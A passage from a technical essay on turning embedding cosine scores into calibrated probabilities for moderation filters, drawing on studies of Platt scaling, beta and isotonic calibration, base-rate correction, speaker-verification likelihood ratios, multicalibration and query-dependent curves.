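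p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(c + a ln u − b ln(1 − u))))

where a and b can't be negative. Any standard program for logistic regression can fit the three numbers, using ln u and −ln(1 − u) as its two inputs. If one of the weights comes out negative, the operator can drop that input and fit again.

In practice, the beta curve differs from Platt scaling mainly at high cosines. With a = 5, b = 3 and c = −6.38, it also gives a probability of 0.50 at a cosine of 0.8. At 0.99 it gives 0.9999, whereas the Platt curve above gives 0.978 and can't exceed 0.982 even for identical texts. At a cosine of exactly 1, ln(1 − u) is minus infinity, so any positive b gives exact copies a probability of 1. This suits a list of banned images better than a policy that lets people quote forbidden text, since an exact copy may then be allowed.

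### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression assumes no particular shape. It finds the non-decreasing step function with the smallest total squared distance from the labels, usually with the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm. Here "violators" are neighbouring values in the wrong order, not policy violations. The algorithm sorts the cases by score and uses each case's label as its initial estimate. Wherever an estimate is higher than the one for the next score up, it replaces both with their average, weighted by the number of cases behind each. It repeats this until the estimates never decrease as the score rises.

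| Cosine | Label | First merges | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.68 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.71 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 0.79 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 0.83 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0.86 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0.91 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In these eight cases, the violation at 0.71 scores lower than a harmless case at 0.75, so the two merge with a shared estimate of 1/2. The next case, at 0.79, is harmless and its estimate of 0 is lower than 1/2, so it joins them and the shared estimate drops to 1/3. The cases at 0.83 and 0.86 merge at 1/2, and the estimates no longer decrease as the score rises.

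The method is weak at the ends of the table, where it relies on too few cases. It uses one case to assign a probability of 1 to every future message scoring 0.91 or more, and two cases to assign a probability of 0 to those scoring 0.68 or less.

### How many labels each map needs

A curve with two or three fitted parameters needs fewer labeled cases than one with a free shape. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana calibrated boosted decision trees on eight classification problems, using between 32 and 8,192 calibration cases. With fewer than about 2,000 cases, Platt scaling had lower squared error than isotonic regression, which tended to overfit samples that small.

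The 2,000 figure is not a general rule. *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) used only tens of labelled examples to estimate how well classifiers perform on rare categories, and its method worked better with isotonic regression than with Platt scaling. For a moderation filter, the number of violations probably matters more than the total number of cases. Two violations among 2,000 cases are too few to fit any of the three curves reliably at high scores.

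Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026), in *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, ran a much larger comparison, with 21 classifiers on real tabular data. Beta calibration reduced log-loss in 67.1% of cases and by 13.7% on average. Platt scaling reduced it in only 49.8% of cases, but still by 9.75% on average. Isotonic regression increased log-loss slightly on average, yet it improved the Brier score by 3.74%, almost as much as beta calibration did. This is probably because isotonic regression can give probabilities of exactly 0 and 1, and log-loss penalizes confident mistakes far more heavily than the Brier score does.

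These results weakly favour beta calibration as a first choice. Most of the classifiers already produced outputs meant as probabilities, and the strongest classifiers often got worse after calibration. A raw cosine score is much further from a probability, so almost any sensible map should improve it, and the choice of map should matter less.

### What an increasing map leaves unchanged

A strictly increasing map keeps the scores in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change. Brown and Russell point out that this holds within demographic groups as well as overall. In ten tests on face photographs, they compared the worst-served group's AUROC under Platt scaling and beta calibration. The two values agreed to four decimal places in six tests and differed by at most 0.0007 in the others, where the beta program did not force the curve to increase.

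Isotonic regression can change the AUROC a little by creating ties. In the eight-case example, violations score higher than harmless cases in 11 of the 15 possible pairs, an AUROC of 0.73. After the merges, three of the four misordered pairs become ties, each counted as half a correct pair, and the AUROC rises to 0.83. This is not a real improvement, because the algorithm used these same labels to decide which cases to merge.

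A filter that blocks at a Platt-scaled probability of 0.5 blocks exactly the same messages as one that blocks at the matching cosine, which is 0.8 in the example. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) reports a test of this with rules that accept a model's output when its confidence is high enough. When the rule accepted a fixed share of the development cases, Platt scaling changed no decisions in any of 88 combinations of model and data source. When the rule used a fixed cutoff of 0.9, calibration changed the raw confidence to which that cutoff corresponded, and on one source the error rate among accepted cases fell from 7.9% to 5.4%.

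The fitted curve lets the operator calculate a cutoff instead of finding it by trial and error. If missing a violation does four times as much harm as blocking a harmless message, blocking is worthwhile when 4p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above 0.2. On the example curve, that is a cosine of about 0.73.

Better ranking requires more information than the cosine provides. In *FairCal*, Salvador, Cairns and colleagues (2021) studied a face verification system, which decides whether two photographs show the same person. At an overall false-match rate of 5%, the system wrongly matched Black people 15 times as often as white people. Calibrating the cosine alone left that disparity in place. Grouping the face embeddings into 100 clusters and fitting a separate beta curve for each cut the ratio to 1.2.

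Brown and Russell achieved something similar without clusters by giving the map the midpoint of the two embeddings and a measure of how crowded the area around that midpoint is. With one older face encoder, this raised the AUROC for the worst-served group from 0.812 to 0.881, although the midpoint alone was barely better than guessing. Extra inputs can also make results worse. On one small dataset, a small neural network with more than 500,000 parameters lowered the worst-group AUROC from 0.972 to 0.866.

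### Six encoders on one human scale

Tacheny's comparison of six encoders is the most direct test of calibrated text cosines. It used the STS Benchmark, a public collection of sentence pairs that people rated for similarity from 0 to 5, with the ratings rescaled to 0–1. Tacheny fitted all three maps to each encoder on 5,749 pairs and tested them on another 1,379. Because the ratings are graded rather than yes-or-no, Tacheny minimised the squared distance from them instead of the log-loss, and computed the ECE by comparing average scores with average ratings.

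Before calibration, the encoders ranked the pairs about equally well, with Spearman correlations between 0.813 and 0.864, but their cosine scores were not comparable. Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.763 on one encoder and 0.189 on another. People rated 24.5% of the test pairs at 0.8 or higher, while a cosine threshold of 0.8 accepted 17.5% of the pairs with all-mpnet and 84.5% with gte-base.

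The maps removed most of this difference, lowering the ECE from as high as 0.359 to between 0.013 and 0.039 for every combination of encoder and map. The choice of map changed an encoder's ECE by at most 0.004, and the ties from isotonic regression changed the Spearman correlation by at most 0.0007. The table gives the results for the S-shaped curve. It includes two other datasets, SICK-R and STR-2022, to which Tacheny applied the same curves without refitting. Precision is the share of accepted pairs that people rated at 0.8 or higher.

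| Encoder | ECE on STS, raw → calibrated | Precision at 0.8, raw → calibrated | ECE on SICK-R, raw → calibrated | ECE on STR-2022, raw → calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| paraphrase-mpnet | 0.087 → 0.018 | 67.2% → 83.2% | 0.056 → 0.086 | 0.031 → 0.125 |
| all-MiniLM | 0.084 → 0.025 | 63.9% → 85.0% | 0.051 → 0.088 | 0.046 → 0.137 |
| all-mpnet | 0.042 → 0.039 | 73.4% → 80.3% | 0.041 → 0.111 | 0.046 → 0.140 |
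| bge-base | 0.220 → 0.025 | 52.3% → 84.9% | 0.117 → 0.096 | 0.159 → 0.115 |
| e5-base | 0.354 → 0.016 | 29.6% → 84.7% | 0.252 → 0.099 | 0.340 → 0.140 |
| gte-base | 0.359 → 0.021 | 29.0% → 82.8% | 0.262 → 0.072 | 0.357 → 0.083 |

The three maps raised precision at a threshold of 0.8 from between 29.0% and 73.4% to between 78.9% and 85.9%. They did not reorder the pairs, so a higher cosine threshold would have given the same precision on e5-base. With the maps, though, one threshold works about equally well for six encoders. Precision does not account for similar pairs that score below the threshold.

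People gave many near-identical pairs the top rating, but the S-shaped curve can't reach 1, and no calibrated score on the test set reached 0.9. A filter with a threshold of 0.9 would therefore have accepted nothing. Tacheny recommends beta calibration or isotonic regression for thresholds above 0.85.

Calibration also reduced the average gap between two encoders' scores for the same pair, from 0.181 to between 0.073 and 0.078. Some gap has to remain because any two encoders rank the pairs in opposite orders in 8.0% to 14.8% of comparisons between pairs, and increasing maps can't change the order of either encoder's scores.

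The calibrated values were much less accurate on SICK-R, where the ECE was between 0.064 and 0.111, and on STR-2022, where it was between 0.079 and 0.140. For the first three encoders in the table, the scores calibrated with the STS curves were worse than the raw cosines on both datasets.

The errors all went in the same direction, with people giving higher ratings than the curves predicted, so the encoders stayed comparable. The average gap between them still fell from 0.169 to at most 0.078 on SICK-R, and from 0.232 to at most 0.085 on STR-2022.

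Tacheny thinks the rating instructions are the most plausible cause. The STS raters judged similarity, while the others judged relatedness, and two sentences can be closely related without meaning the same thing. The sentences also differed between the datasets, so the experiment can't show whether the instructions or the sentences caused the errors. If the instructions are the cause, the curves failed in the same way that a map from score to probability fails after a policy revision, when the criterion for the labels changes.

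### From similarity ratings to violations

Tacheny's curves predict the average similarity people would see between two texts, not the probability of a violation. Tacheny makes the same point about caches that reuse a stored answer when a new question resembles an old one. A calibrated score does not give the probability that the stored answer is correct.

The same method can easily be applied to policy violations by replacing the ratings with labels of 1 for violations and 0 for everything else. The average label at a given cosine is then the share of violations at that cosine. However, no published study seems to have fitted such a curve to embedding cosines and policy-violation labels and tested it on new cases, so it is unknown how well the method would work on real moderation traffic.

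The closest studies have either suitable labels or suitable scores, but not both. In *NEXUS*, Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026) calibrated a risk score against safe and unsafe labels for plans proposed by an AI agent. They computed the score from nine features of the plan, such as whether a step is irreversible, not from cosine similarity. Platt scaling cut the ECE by a factor of about 6.5, to 0.013. Isotonic regression had a slightly better Brier score, but they preferred Platt scaling because they had only 60 cases for calibration. All the plans were generated from nine templates, so the test plans closely resembled those used for fitting, and real plans would probably be harder. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, Xiao (2026) tested a guardrail that puts word-overlap scores through a fixed logistic curve, and found that it often flagged replies that users had explicitly allowed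 to quote a source.

Face verification shows that a cosine can be converted into a probability, in this case the probability that two photographs show the same person. But face encoders learn from photographs labelled by person, so their cosines measure almost exactly what the map has to predict, whereas a text encoder's training has nothing to do with a company's rules. Even for faces, Salvador and colleagues expected that a substantially different dataset would most likely need a new calibration.

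## How the rarity of violations changes what a score means

Suppose a filter's cutoff catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of other messages. On a test set of 500 violations and 500 harmless messages, it flags 450 violations and 5 harmless messages, so 98.9% of its flags are correct. Now suppose that one in 1,000 live messages is a violation. Among 100,000 messages, the filter flags 90 of the 100 violations and 999 of the 99,900 harmless messages, so only 8.3% of its flags are correct. Only the base rate, the share of violations among all messages, differs between the two cases, which have the same encoder, policy, cutoff and AUROC.

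### Likelihood ratios

Call the base rate π. Let f₁(s) be the share of violations that score close to s, and f₀(s) the share of other cases that do. Then πf₁(s) of all cases are violations with that score, and (1 − π)f₀(s) are other cases with that score. Dividing one by the other gives the odds of a violation:

odds at score s = [f₁(s) / f₀(s)] × [π / (1 − π)]

The fraction f₁(s)/f₀(s) is the likelihood ratio of the score, which is how many times more often the score occurs among violations than among other cases. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

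log-odds of a violation = log likelihood ratio + log-odds of the base rate

If one case in 1,000 is a violation, the log-odds of the base rate are log(1/999), or −6.91. A score must therefore have a likelihood ratio of 999 to raise the probability of a violation to 50%.

| Likelihood ratio of the score | Base rate 50% | Base rate 1% | Base rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.9% | 9.2% | 1.0% |
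| 99 | 99.0% | 50.0% | 9.0% |
| 999 | 99.9% | 91.0% | 50.0% |

The earlier cutoff, a probability of 0.2 when a miss does four times as much harm as a wrongful block, is equivalent to odds of 1/4. By the same calculation, a score needs a likelihood ratio of about 250 to reach those odds at a base rate of 0.1%, and about 25 at 1%. An operator who knows the likelihood ratio of each score can therefore move the score cutoff when the base rate or the relative harm of the two errors changes, without refitting anything.

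### Correcting a curve for the true base rate

A calibration curve from a balanced sample has a base rate of 50% built into it. Correcting it means subtracting the log-odds of the sample's base rate from the curve's log-odds and adding the log-odds of the true base rate. For example, suppose the curve gives a probability of 0.99 and the true base rate is 0.1%. The curve's log-odds are 4.60, the sample base rate's are 0, and the true base rate's are −6.91. The corrected log-odds are 4.60 − 0 − 6.91 = −2.31, which is a probability of about 0.09.

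For Platt scaling, the correction changes only the offset. The earlier example curve had a slope of 20 and an offset of −16. If it came from a balanced sample and the true base rate is 0.1%, the offset becomes −22.91. Even identical texts, with a cosine of 1, then get a probability of only 5%, so a filter that blocks above 20% would never block anything.

The correction applies only when an operator has enriched a sample by label, for example by adding old violations from an archive. A sample enriched by score, with extra cases from the top of the scale, already gives the right curve, and applying the correction would make its probabilities far too low.

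The correction also assumes that the distribution of scores within each class stays the same. This is reasonable if the same spammers send ten times as many of the same messages. It is wrong if the obvious offenders leave and the rest paraphrase, because violations then score lower. It is also wrong if a news event leads harmless users to discuss a forbidden subject, because a larger share of harmless messages then scores high.

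This assumption often fails for archives. If an earlier filter acted only on cosines above 0.8, an archive of what it caught contains no violations below 0.8, and adjusting for the base rate cannot correct the curve in that range.

### Which part of the old data still holds

The opposite assumption is that the calibration curve stays fixed while the distribution of scores changes. For example, violations might become rarer because fewer messages come near the forbidden subject. If a message with a given score is still as likely to be a violation as before, the old curve needs no correction.

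The two assumptions can give quite different answers. Suppose the old curve gives a 30% probability of violation at a cosine of 0.8, and violations, already rare, become half as common. If the score distributions within each class are fixed, the odds at 0.8 halve and the probability falls to about 18%. If the curve is fixed, the probability remains 30%.

Wu and Resnick (2024) studied this choice in *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, for estimating how common something is in new, unlabelled data. They say fixed score distributions make sense when the label produces the content, as when buyers form an opinion of a product and then write a review. A fixed curve makes more sense when the content produces the label, as when readers see a comment and judge it toxic.

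Most moderation resembles the second case, but the curve can still change because two kinds of message can share a score and differ in how often they break the policy. If threats and news reports quoting threats both score around 0.8, and the reports become more common, the probability of a violation at 0.8 falls even though reviewers judge every message as before.

Wu and Resnick simulated both situations with 20,000 old and 20,000 new cases, using a classifier that separated the classes well and one that separated them badly. They then estimated the rate in the new data under each assumption.

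| What really stayed fixed | Classifier | Old rate | True new rate | Estimate assuming fixed score distributions | Estimate assuming fixed curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score distributions | strong | 20.0% | 60.0% | 60.2% | 52.6% |
| Score distributions | weak | 20.0% | 60.0% | 60.5% | 23.9% |
| Curve | strong | 23.1% | 59.7% | 63.1% | 58.2% |
| Curve | weak | 31.2% | 33.4% | 98.0% | 33.3% |

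With the strong classifier, the wrong assumption produced errors of a few percentage points. With the weak one, the estimate left out most of a threefold increase in one case and rose to 98% after a tiny increase in the other. Choosing the wrong assumption therefore leads to much larger errors when a filter's cosines barely separate violations from other messages than when they separate them well.

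Wu and Resnick also applied both methods to comments about news stories on Reddit, Twitter/X and YouTube in 2022. The scores were toxicity ratings from Jigsaw's Perspective API, not cosines. For calibration, five crowdworkers labelled each of about 1,150 comments per platform from August 2021, and the majority label counted. In this sample, fewer than half of the comments with a score of 0.5 were toxic, and a comment with that score was more likely to be toxic on YouTube than on the other two platforms.

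Their estimates put the share of toxic comments at 12.93% on YouTube, 9.39% on Twitter/X and 7.75% on Reddit. The choice of assumption affected the estimates much more than sampling error did. For late 2022, Twitter/X was estimated to be less toxic than Reddit if the score distributions were assumed to be fixed, but more toxic if the curve was.

In May 2022, Perspective changed and began giving many comments much lower scores. This gave Wu and Resnick some evidence about which assumption was better. They fitted a separate curve for the new version, using the same labelled comments. The estimates that assumed a fixed curve then changed little, while those that assumed fixed score distributions dropped sharply. Since actual toxicity probably didn't drop on all three platforms that same week, they took this as a reason to prefer the fixed curve for this task. The check is sensible, but agreement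 between two versions of one service is weaker evidence than new labels would be. Wu and Resnick also suggest labelling a second sample from the new data to see which property held.

For very rare violations, new labels are close to essential. Take the cutoff that catches 90% of violations and flags 1% of other messages. If it flags a share F of the traffic, then F = 0.9π + 0.01(1 − π), and the base rate is

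π = (F − 0.01) / 0.89

With a true base rate of 0.1%, F is 1.089% and the formula gives the right answer. But if harmless traffic changes slightly, so that the cutoff flags 1.1% of it, the estimate more than doubles, to 0.21%. If the cutoff flags 0.9% of it, the estimate is below zero. Labelling a few hundred of the flagged messages avoids this problem because it directly measures what share of them are violations.

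### Voice cosines as likelihood ratios

Speaker verification systems decide whether two recordings come from the same person, for example when a customer phones a bank. Many of them compare two voice embeddings by their cosine similarity, s. Researchers routinely convert s into a log likelihood ratio with a linear function, w₀ + w₁s, and fit w₀ and w₁ by logistic regression on pairs of recordings whose speakers are known.

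This is Platt scaling with the base rate removed. Barlow, Nini and Manino (2026) explain in *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* that the fit must give the two classes equal prior probability. The log-odds of the base rate are then 0, so the fitted log-odds equal the log likelihood ratio. A bank or a court can add its own prior log-odds afterwards.

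The usual measure of quality is the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr:

Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over same-speaker pairs + average of log₂(1 + LR) over different-speaker pairs]

A same-speaker pair with a likelihood ratio of 100 adds a penalty of 0.014, but one with a ratio of 1/100 adds 6.66, so Cllr penalises confident mistakes heavily. A system that always outputs a ratio of 1, meaning "no evidence either way", has a Cllr of 1, so a system with a higher Cllr is worse than no system. Cllr penalises both poor discrimination and poor calibration. It weights the two classes equally, so the proportion of same-speaker pairs in the test set doesn't affect it, which would make it a useful measure for moderation filters too.

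Raw cosines do badly on Cllr no matter how well they rank pairs. A cosine can't exceed 1, so if it is used as a log likelihood ratio, the likelihood ratio can't exceed e (about 2.7). Even a system that gave every same-speaker pair a cosine of 1 and every other pair a cosine of 0 would have a Cllr of 0.73.

Bousquet and Rouvier (2026), in *Entropy-aware logistic regression for fusion of large-scale speaker recognition systems*, report almost exactly this pattern. They tested nine systems on 7.4 million comparisons involving 2,000 speakers. The equal error rate, measured at the cutoff where a system rejects the same share of true matches as it accepts of false ones, was only 2.3% to 3.3%. Yet the Cllr of the raw cosines was between 0.796 and 0.821.

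Combining the cosines from three of these systems with logistic regression lowered the Cllr to 0.157 and the equal error rate to 1.72%. Using several systems accounts for some of the improvement, but the best of the three already had an equal error rate of 2.32%, so most of the fall in Cllr probably came from putting the scores on the right scale.

*Joint Optimization of Speaker and Spoof Detectors for Spoofing-Robust Automatic Speaker Verification* (Kurnaz, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) reports a much smaller improvement. Its system checks both who is speaking and whether the speech is real. Calibration lowered the Cllr of the system's speaker cosines only from 0.855 to 0.832. Kurnaz and colleagues attribute the small change to cosines being bounded and already fairly well calibrated.

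That explanation is hard to accept, because a Cllr of 0.83 is close to that of a system with no information. The complete system had an equal error rate of 8.0% for telling speakers apart. If scores are normally distributed with equal variance in each class, a well-calibrated system with that error rate would have a Cllr of about 0.28. A likelier reason is that Kurnaz and colleagues trained the calibration step jointly with the rest of the system, mainly to improve its final decisions rather than to make the speaker scores accurate likelihood ratios. The result is therefore weak evidence about how well a separately fitted line would work.

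### Calibration on new recordings

Cllr removes the effect of the base rate, but the fitted line can still lose accuracy on new data. Bousquet and Rouvier applied their method to public test sets without adjusting it to them. With all the systems available for each test combined, they got an equal error rate of 2.00% and a Cllr of 0.085 on a mainly Persian test, and 2.82% and 0.278 on one covering 101 languages. Cllr more than tripled while the equal error rate rose by less than half, which suggests that calibration suffered, though the shape of the score distributions also affects Cllr.

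*WeDefense* (Zhang, Rohdin and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger loss in detectors of fake audio, whose scores come from the output probabilities of trained classifiers rather than from cosines. The researchers fitted the calibration on a development set and tested it on an evaluation set that included new kinds of attack. One detector's Cllr rose from 0.076 to 0.564 and another's from 0.538 to 0.914. The detectors also ranked worse on the new data, and the better one's equal error rate rose from 1.2% to 8.1%. By the same normal approximation as above, ranking alone would explain a Cllr of about 0.28 for that detector, so roughly half of the 0.564 is probably a loss of calibration. Calibration still helped, because without it both detectors had a Cllr above 1 on the evaluation set.

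Calibrating on too few labelled pairs can cause a similar problem. Barlow and colleagues studied authorship verification, which asks whether the same person wrote two texts. They calibrated their scores, which were also not cosines, by the same logistic regression. On twelve collections of texts, the Cllr ranged from 0.219 for chat logs to 0.888 for academic papers. Two other collections had only 40 and 60 labelled pairs for calibration, and some combinations of text lengths in them gave a Cllr above 1, which Barlow and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

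Barlow and colleagues also point out that nobody has defined how closely calibration texts must resemble the texts in a case, so a forensic expert has to make that judgment and defend it in court. Moderators face the same choice when they decide which harmless messages to include in a calibration sample.

### Similarity and typicality

A likelihood ratio weighs how similar two items are against how typical that similarity is in the relevant population, whereas a cosine measures only the similarity. *Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese* (2026) describes the ratio's numerator as measuring similarity and its denominator as measuring typicality. Typicality matters because the same degree of resemblance between two voices is stronger evidence that they belong to one person when the voices are very unusual than when they share a common accent.

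Typicality matters just as much for a filter. Suppose 5% of violations score close to 0.8 against Kong's forbidden phrase "Guidance on violating company IT policies". In general office traffic, perhaps 0.05% of harmless messages score about the same, so the likelihood ratio is 100. At an IT help desk, where nearly everyone asks about IT policy, perhaps 2% of harmless messages do, so the likelihood ratio is 2.5. At a base rate of 0.1%, the same score then gives a 9% probability of a violation in the office and 0.25% at the help desk.

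Calibrating the cosine accounts for typicality only on average, because every pair with the same score gets the same likelihood ratio. *Reconciling common source, specific source, feature based and score based likelihood ratios* (2024) reports that Neumann and Ausdemore oppose score-based ratios altogether and that they constructed scenarios in which the score is misleading. Their objection shows that a score discards information, but not that the ratio is wrong for the score itself, since pairs with that score can still be, say, 100 times more common among true matches than among non-matches.

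The alternative is to compute the ratio from the embeddings themselves, using a model of how they vary within and between speakers. According to *Feature-Based Likelihood Ratios for Forensic Science* (2026), this approach modestly lowered the Cllr for voice embeddings, from 0.189 to 0.163. Such models also need calibration. In a similar study of glass fragments, calibration error made up 70% of the Cllr.

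Speaker verification has a simpler method, which compares each recording with a cohort of other people's voices. For each of the two recordings, the system finds the cohort members with the highest cosines and computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of those cosines. The normalised score is

½ × [(s − μ₁)/σ₁ + (s − μ₂)/σ₂]

Suppose two recordings have a cosine similarity of 0.60. If the first recording's similarities to its closest cohort voices average 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.06, and the second's average 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.08, the normalised score is (5 + 2.5)/2 = 3.75. If the average is instead 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.05 for both recordings, the normalised score is only 2, because many other people sound almost as similar.

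Unlike a calibration curve, cohort normalisation can change the order of the pairs and so improve discrimination. *A Unified Uncertainty-Aware Back-End for Speaker Verification* (Li and Lee, 2026) used the 100 closest cohort voices for each recording. On the hardest of three tests, normalisation lowered one encoder's equal error rate from 1.98% to 1.81% and another's from 1.66% to 1.62%. *Kiwano* (Rouvier and Bousquet, 2026) used a cohort of 200 speakers, which lowered the equal error rate on the same test from 1.02% to 0.97%. A further calibration step, which also used each recording's average similarity to the cohort, lowered it to 0.92%.

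Li and Lee caution that normalised scores are not necessarily calibrated likelihood ratios, so a system still needs labelled pairs. A text filter's operator could normalise scores in the same way, by comparing each forbidden phrase with a sample of harmless messages, but would still need labels.

Recording quality also affects how informative a cosine score is. Bousquet and Rouvier measured how reliably a system represents each recording. On the test with 101 languages, one system had an equal error rate of 6.35% on the least reliable tenth of comparisons and 1.27% on the most reliable tenth. A single calibration line fitted to all the comparisons is therefore too confident about some and too cautious about others.

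### From the same speaker to a violation

The arithmetic of likelihood ratios, the Cllr and the separation of evidence from base rate all apply to moderation without change. The good results with voice encoders may not carry over, because voice encoders, like face encoders, are trained for the event that the score has to predict. Li and Lee note that this training already pushes different speakers apart by angle.

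Two papers come closer to moderation, each in one respect. *Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems* uses logistic regression to convert cosine distances between text embeddings into likelihood ratios, so the method isn't limited to audio. *VIPBench* (2026) uses a logistic curve to predict from the cosine of two voices whether most listeners think they are the same speaker, so its label is a human judgement, as in moderation. But both test whether two items share a source, and a text can break a rule without sharing a source with anything on the filter's list.

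If violations are rare, even a filter as accurate as a good speaker-recognition system would be wrong about most of the messages it flags. At a cutoff where the filter misses 2% of violations and flags 2% of harmless messages, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 98/2, or 49. If one message in 1,000 is a violation, fewer than 5% of the flags are right. For half of them to be right, a violation has to be 999 times as likely to be flagged as a harmless message. A filter could achieve this by catching 50% of violations while flagging only 0.05% of harmless messages. A test with 10,000 harmless messages would contain about five such false alarms, too few to measure the rate precisely.

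## Whether one threshold can serve different queries, rules, domains and models

Suppose a filter checks messages against two rules. 1,000 messages score 0.8 against the first rule, and 900 of them violate it. Another 1,000 score 0.8 against the second, but only 100 violate it. A curve fitted to all 2,000 messages maps a score of 0.8 to a 50% probability of violation. The curve is calibrated for the two rules combined, but its estimate is 40 percentage points too low for the first rule and 40 too high for the second.

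This error affects what the filter blocks. If missing a violation does four times as much harm as a wrongful block, the filter should block any message with more than a 20% probability of violation. With the pooled curve, it would block all 2,000 messages, including 1,000 harmless ones. With a separate curve for each rule, it would block only the messages that match the first rule. It would wrongly block 100 messages and miss 100 violations, which does as much harm as 500 wrongful blocks, or half the harm of using the pooled curve.

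The pooled rate also changes with the mix of traffic, as it did for threats and news reports quoting them. If the first rule's share of the messages scoring 0.8 falls to a fifth, the rate drops to 26%.

### Calibration within groups

Scores are calibrated within a group if, among the group's cases scored p, a fraction p are violations. Multicalibration requires this for every group on a list. The groups can overlap, as "messages in Arabic" and "messages checked against the fraud rule" do. *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* (2023) credits the idea to Hébert-Johnson, Kim, Reingold and Rothblum, who introduced it in 2018 in work on algorithmic fairness.

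*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) measures the error for a group g by adding up, over every predicted value v,

|E[g(X) · 1(prediction = v) · (v − Y)]|

where g(X) is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else, and Y is 1 for a violation. The multicalibration error is the largest of these sums over all the groups. If the 2,000 messages were all the traffic, it would be 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, while the ordinary ECE would be 0.

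Expected calibration error (ECE) weights each group by its size. A rule that covers 1% of traffic can't contribute more than 0.01 to the total, even if every probability under it is wrong. An operator with a rare but serious rule should therefore compute the ECE on that rule's cases alone.

Calibration within groups takes more labels than ordinary calibration. For ordinary calibration, the number of labels needed grows as 1/ε², where ε is the acceptable error, because a constant prediction is enough and the labels are only needed to estimate one average. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* proves that the number for calibration within groups grows as 1/ε³, apart from logarithmic factors, when the list of groups may get longer as ε shrinks. Halving the error then takes about eight times as many labels instead of four.

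If the list of groups is fixed, the number of labels needed again grows as 1/ε², but the operator needs enough labels for every combination of groups. Checking a predicted 50% to within 5 percentage points took about 400 held-out cases for one curve, so checking it under each of 20 rules that don't overlap takes about 8,000. Checking it for each rule in each of ten languages takes about 80,000.

### Curves that depend on the query

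Search engines have the same problem on a larger scale, because every query is in effect a new rule. *Relevance Filtering for Embedding-based Retrieval* (Rossi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a solution built at Walmart. The company's search engine retrieves a fixed number of products whose embeddings have the highest cosine with the query, and these often include irrelevant ones. A single cosine cutoff works poorly as a filter because the scores aren't comparable between queries.

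The "Cosine Adapter" is a small neural network that takes the query's embedding and outputs the parameters of a curve that maps cosine scores to probabilities. In the simplest version, these are the slope and offset for Platt scaling. Each query gets its own curve, and the offset can cancel the query-dependent constant that contrastive training leaves in the score. Other versions replace the cosine with its square root, its square, or a power that the network also outputs. Training leaves the encoders frozen and adjusts only the small network, minimising the log-loss on query-result pairs labelled as relevant or not. The network runs once per query, so it adds little computation.

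Unlike a single increasing curve, the adapter can improve discrimination over the whole set of pairs. It keeps the order of results within a query but can change the order between queries, so a result with a cosine of 0.7 for one query can rank above a result with 0.8 for another.

Rossi and colleagues tested it on MS MARCO, a public collection of Bing search queries and text passages, and on Walmart's own product searches. Their main measure was the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of results kept by the filter that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant results that it keeps. The area summarises precision across all levels of recall, with a perfect score of 1. The table compares raw cosines, cosines divided by the highest cosine for the same query, and the linear version of the adapter.

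| Test | Raw cosine | Divided by the query's highest | Cosine Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO, 10 results per query | 0.124 | 0.194 | 0.206 |
| MS MARCO, 1,000 results per query | 0.041 | 0.119 | 0.139 |
| Walmart, encoder trained on ranked lists | 0.707 | 0.737 | 0.859 |
| Walmart, encoder trained contrastively | 0.789 | 0.716 | 0.863 |

The MS MARCO values are low because most queries have only one relevant passage. Each query had 1,000 results. A cutoff that kept 95% of the relevant passages removed 65% of all results with raw cosine and 85% with the linear adapter. For many queries, the raw cosine cutoff kept either all 1,000 results or none. Keeping them all was probably the more common failure, since only 0.6% of queries lost all their results.

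For the query "how much does right at home pay", about wages at a company called Right at Home, the raw cutoff kept 366 passages. The variable-power version of the adapter kept eight, including the relevant one. It was more likely to remove relevant results for queries with rare words or misspellings, such as "sydeny climate".

About four fifths of the adapter's gain on the 1,000-result test came from dividing scores by the query's highest cosine, which needs no labels. But this method always gives the top result a score of 1, so it can't recognise a query with no relevant results. Similarly, a filter that divided each rule's scores by the day's highest would give at least one item a score of 1 for every rule, even on a day without violations. The method also performed worse than raw cosines on Walmart's contrastive encoder.

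In live use, Walmart set the cutoff to keep 99% of relevant products. On about 700 queries whose results changed, human raters found that precision rose by 5.3% in the top five results and by 4.0% in the top ten. Orders and sales did not change significantly in an online experiment.

These results are good evidence that a query-dependent curve filters better than one cutoff, but weaker evidence that its outputs are calibrated probabilities, because Rossi and colleagues measured filtering and ranking, not calibration. They trained the MS MARCO adapter with 31 irrelevant passages for each relevant one, but in the candidate lists of 1,000 results, only about one result in 900 is relevant. If relevant and irrelevant passages each kept the same score distribution, an output of 50% would mean about a 3% probability of relevance. For Walmart, they labelled substitute products 0.5, so the output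 mixes full and partial relevance.

A moderation filter with 20 rules doesn't need such a network, since an operator can fit a curve for each rule. The network is useful when there are too many queries to label data for each one, but it needs many training queries to learn how the curve varies with the embedding. Rossi and colleagues had 503,000 training queries for MS MARCO and 700,000 for Walmart. Twenty rules would give the network only 20 examples, which is hardly enough to predict the curve for a twenty-first.

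### Curves for individual cached answers

Semantic caches reuse a language model's stored answers for similar prompts. Most still apply one global threshold, according to *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (Singh, Wang and colleagues, 2026). *vCache* (Schroeder, Desai and colleagues, 2025) instead fits a separate curve for every stored prompt.

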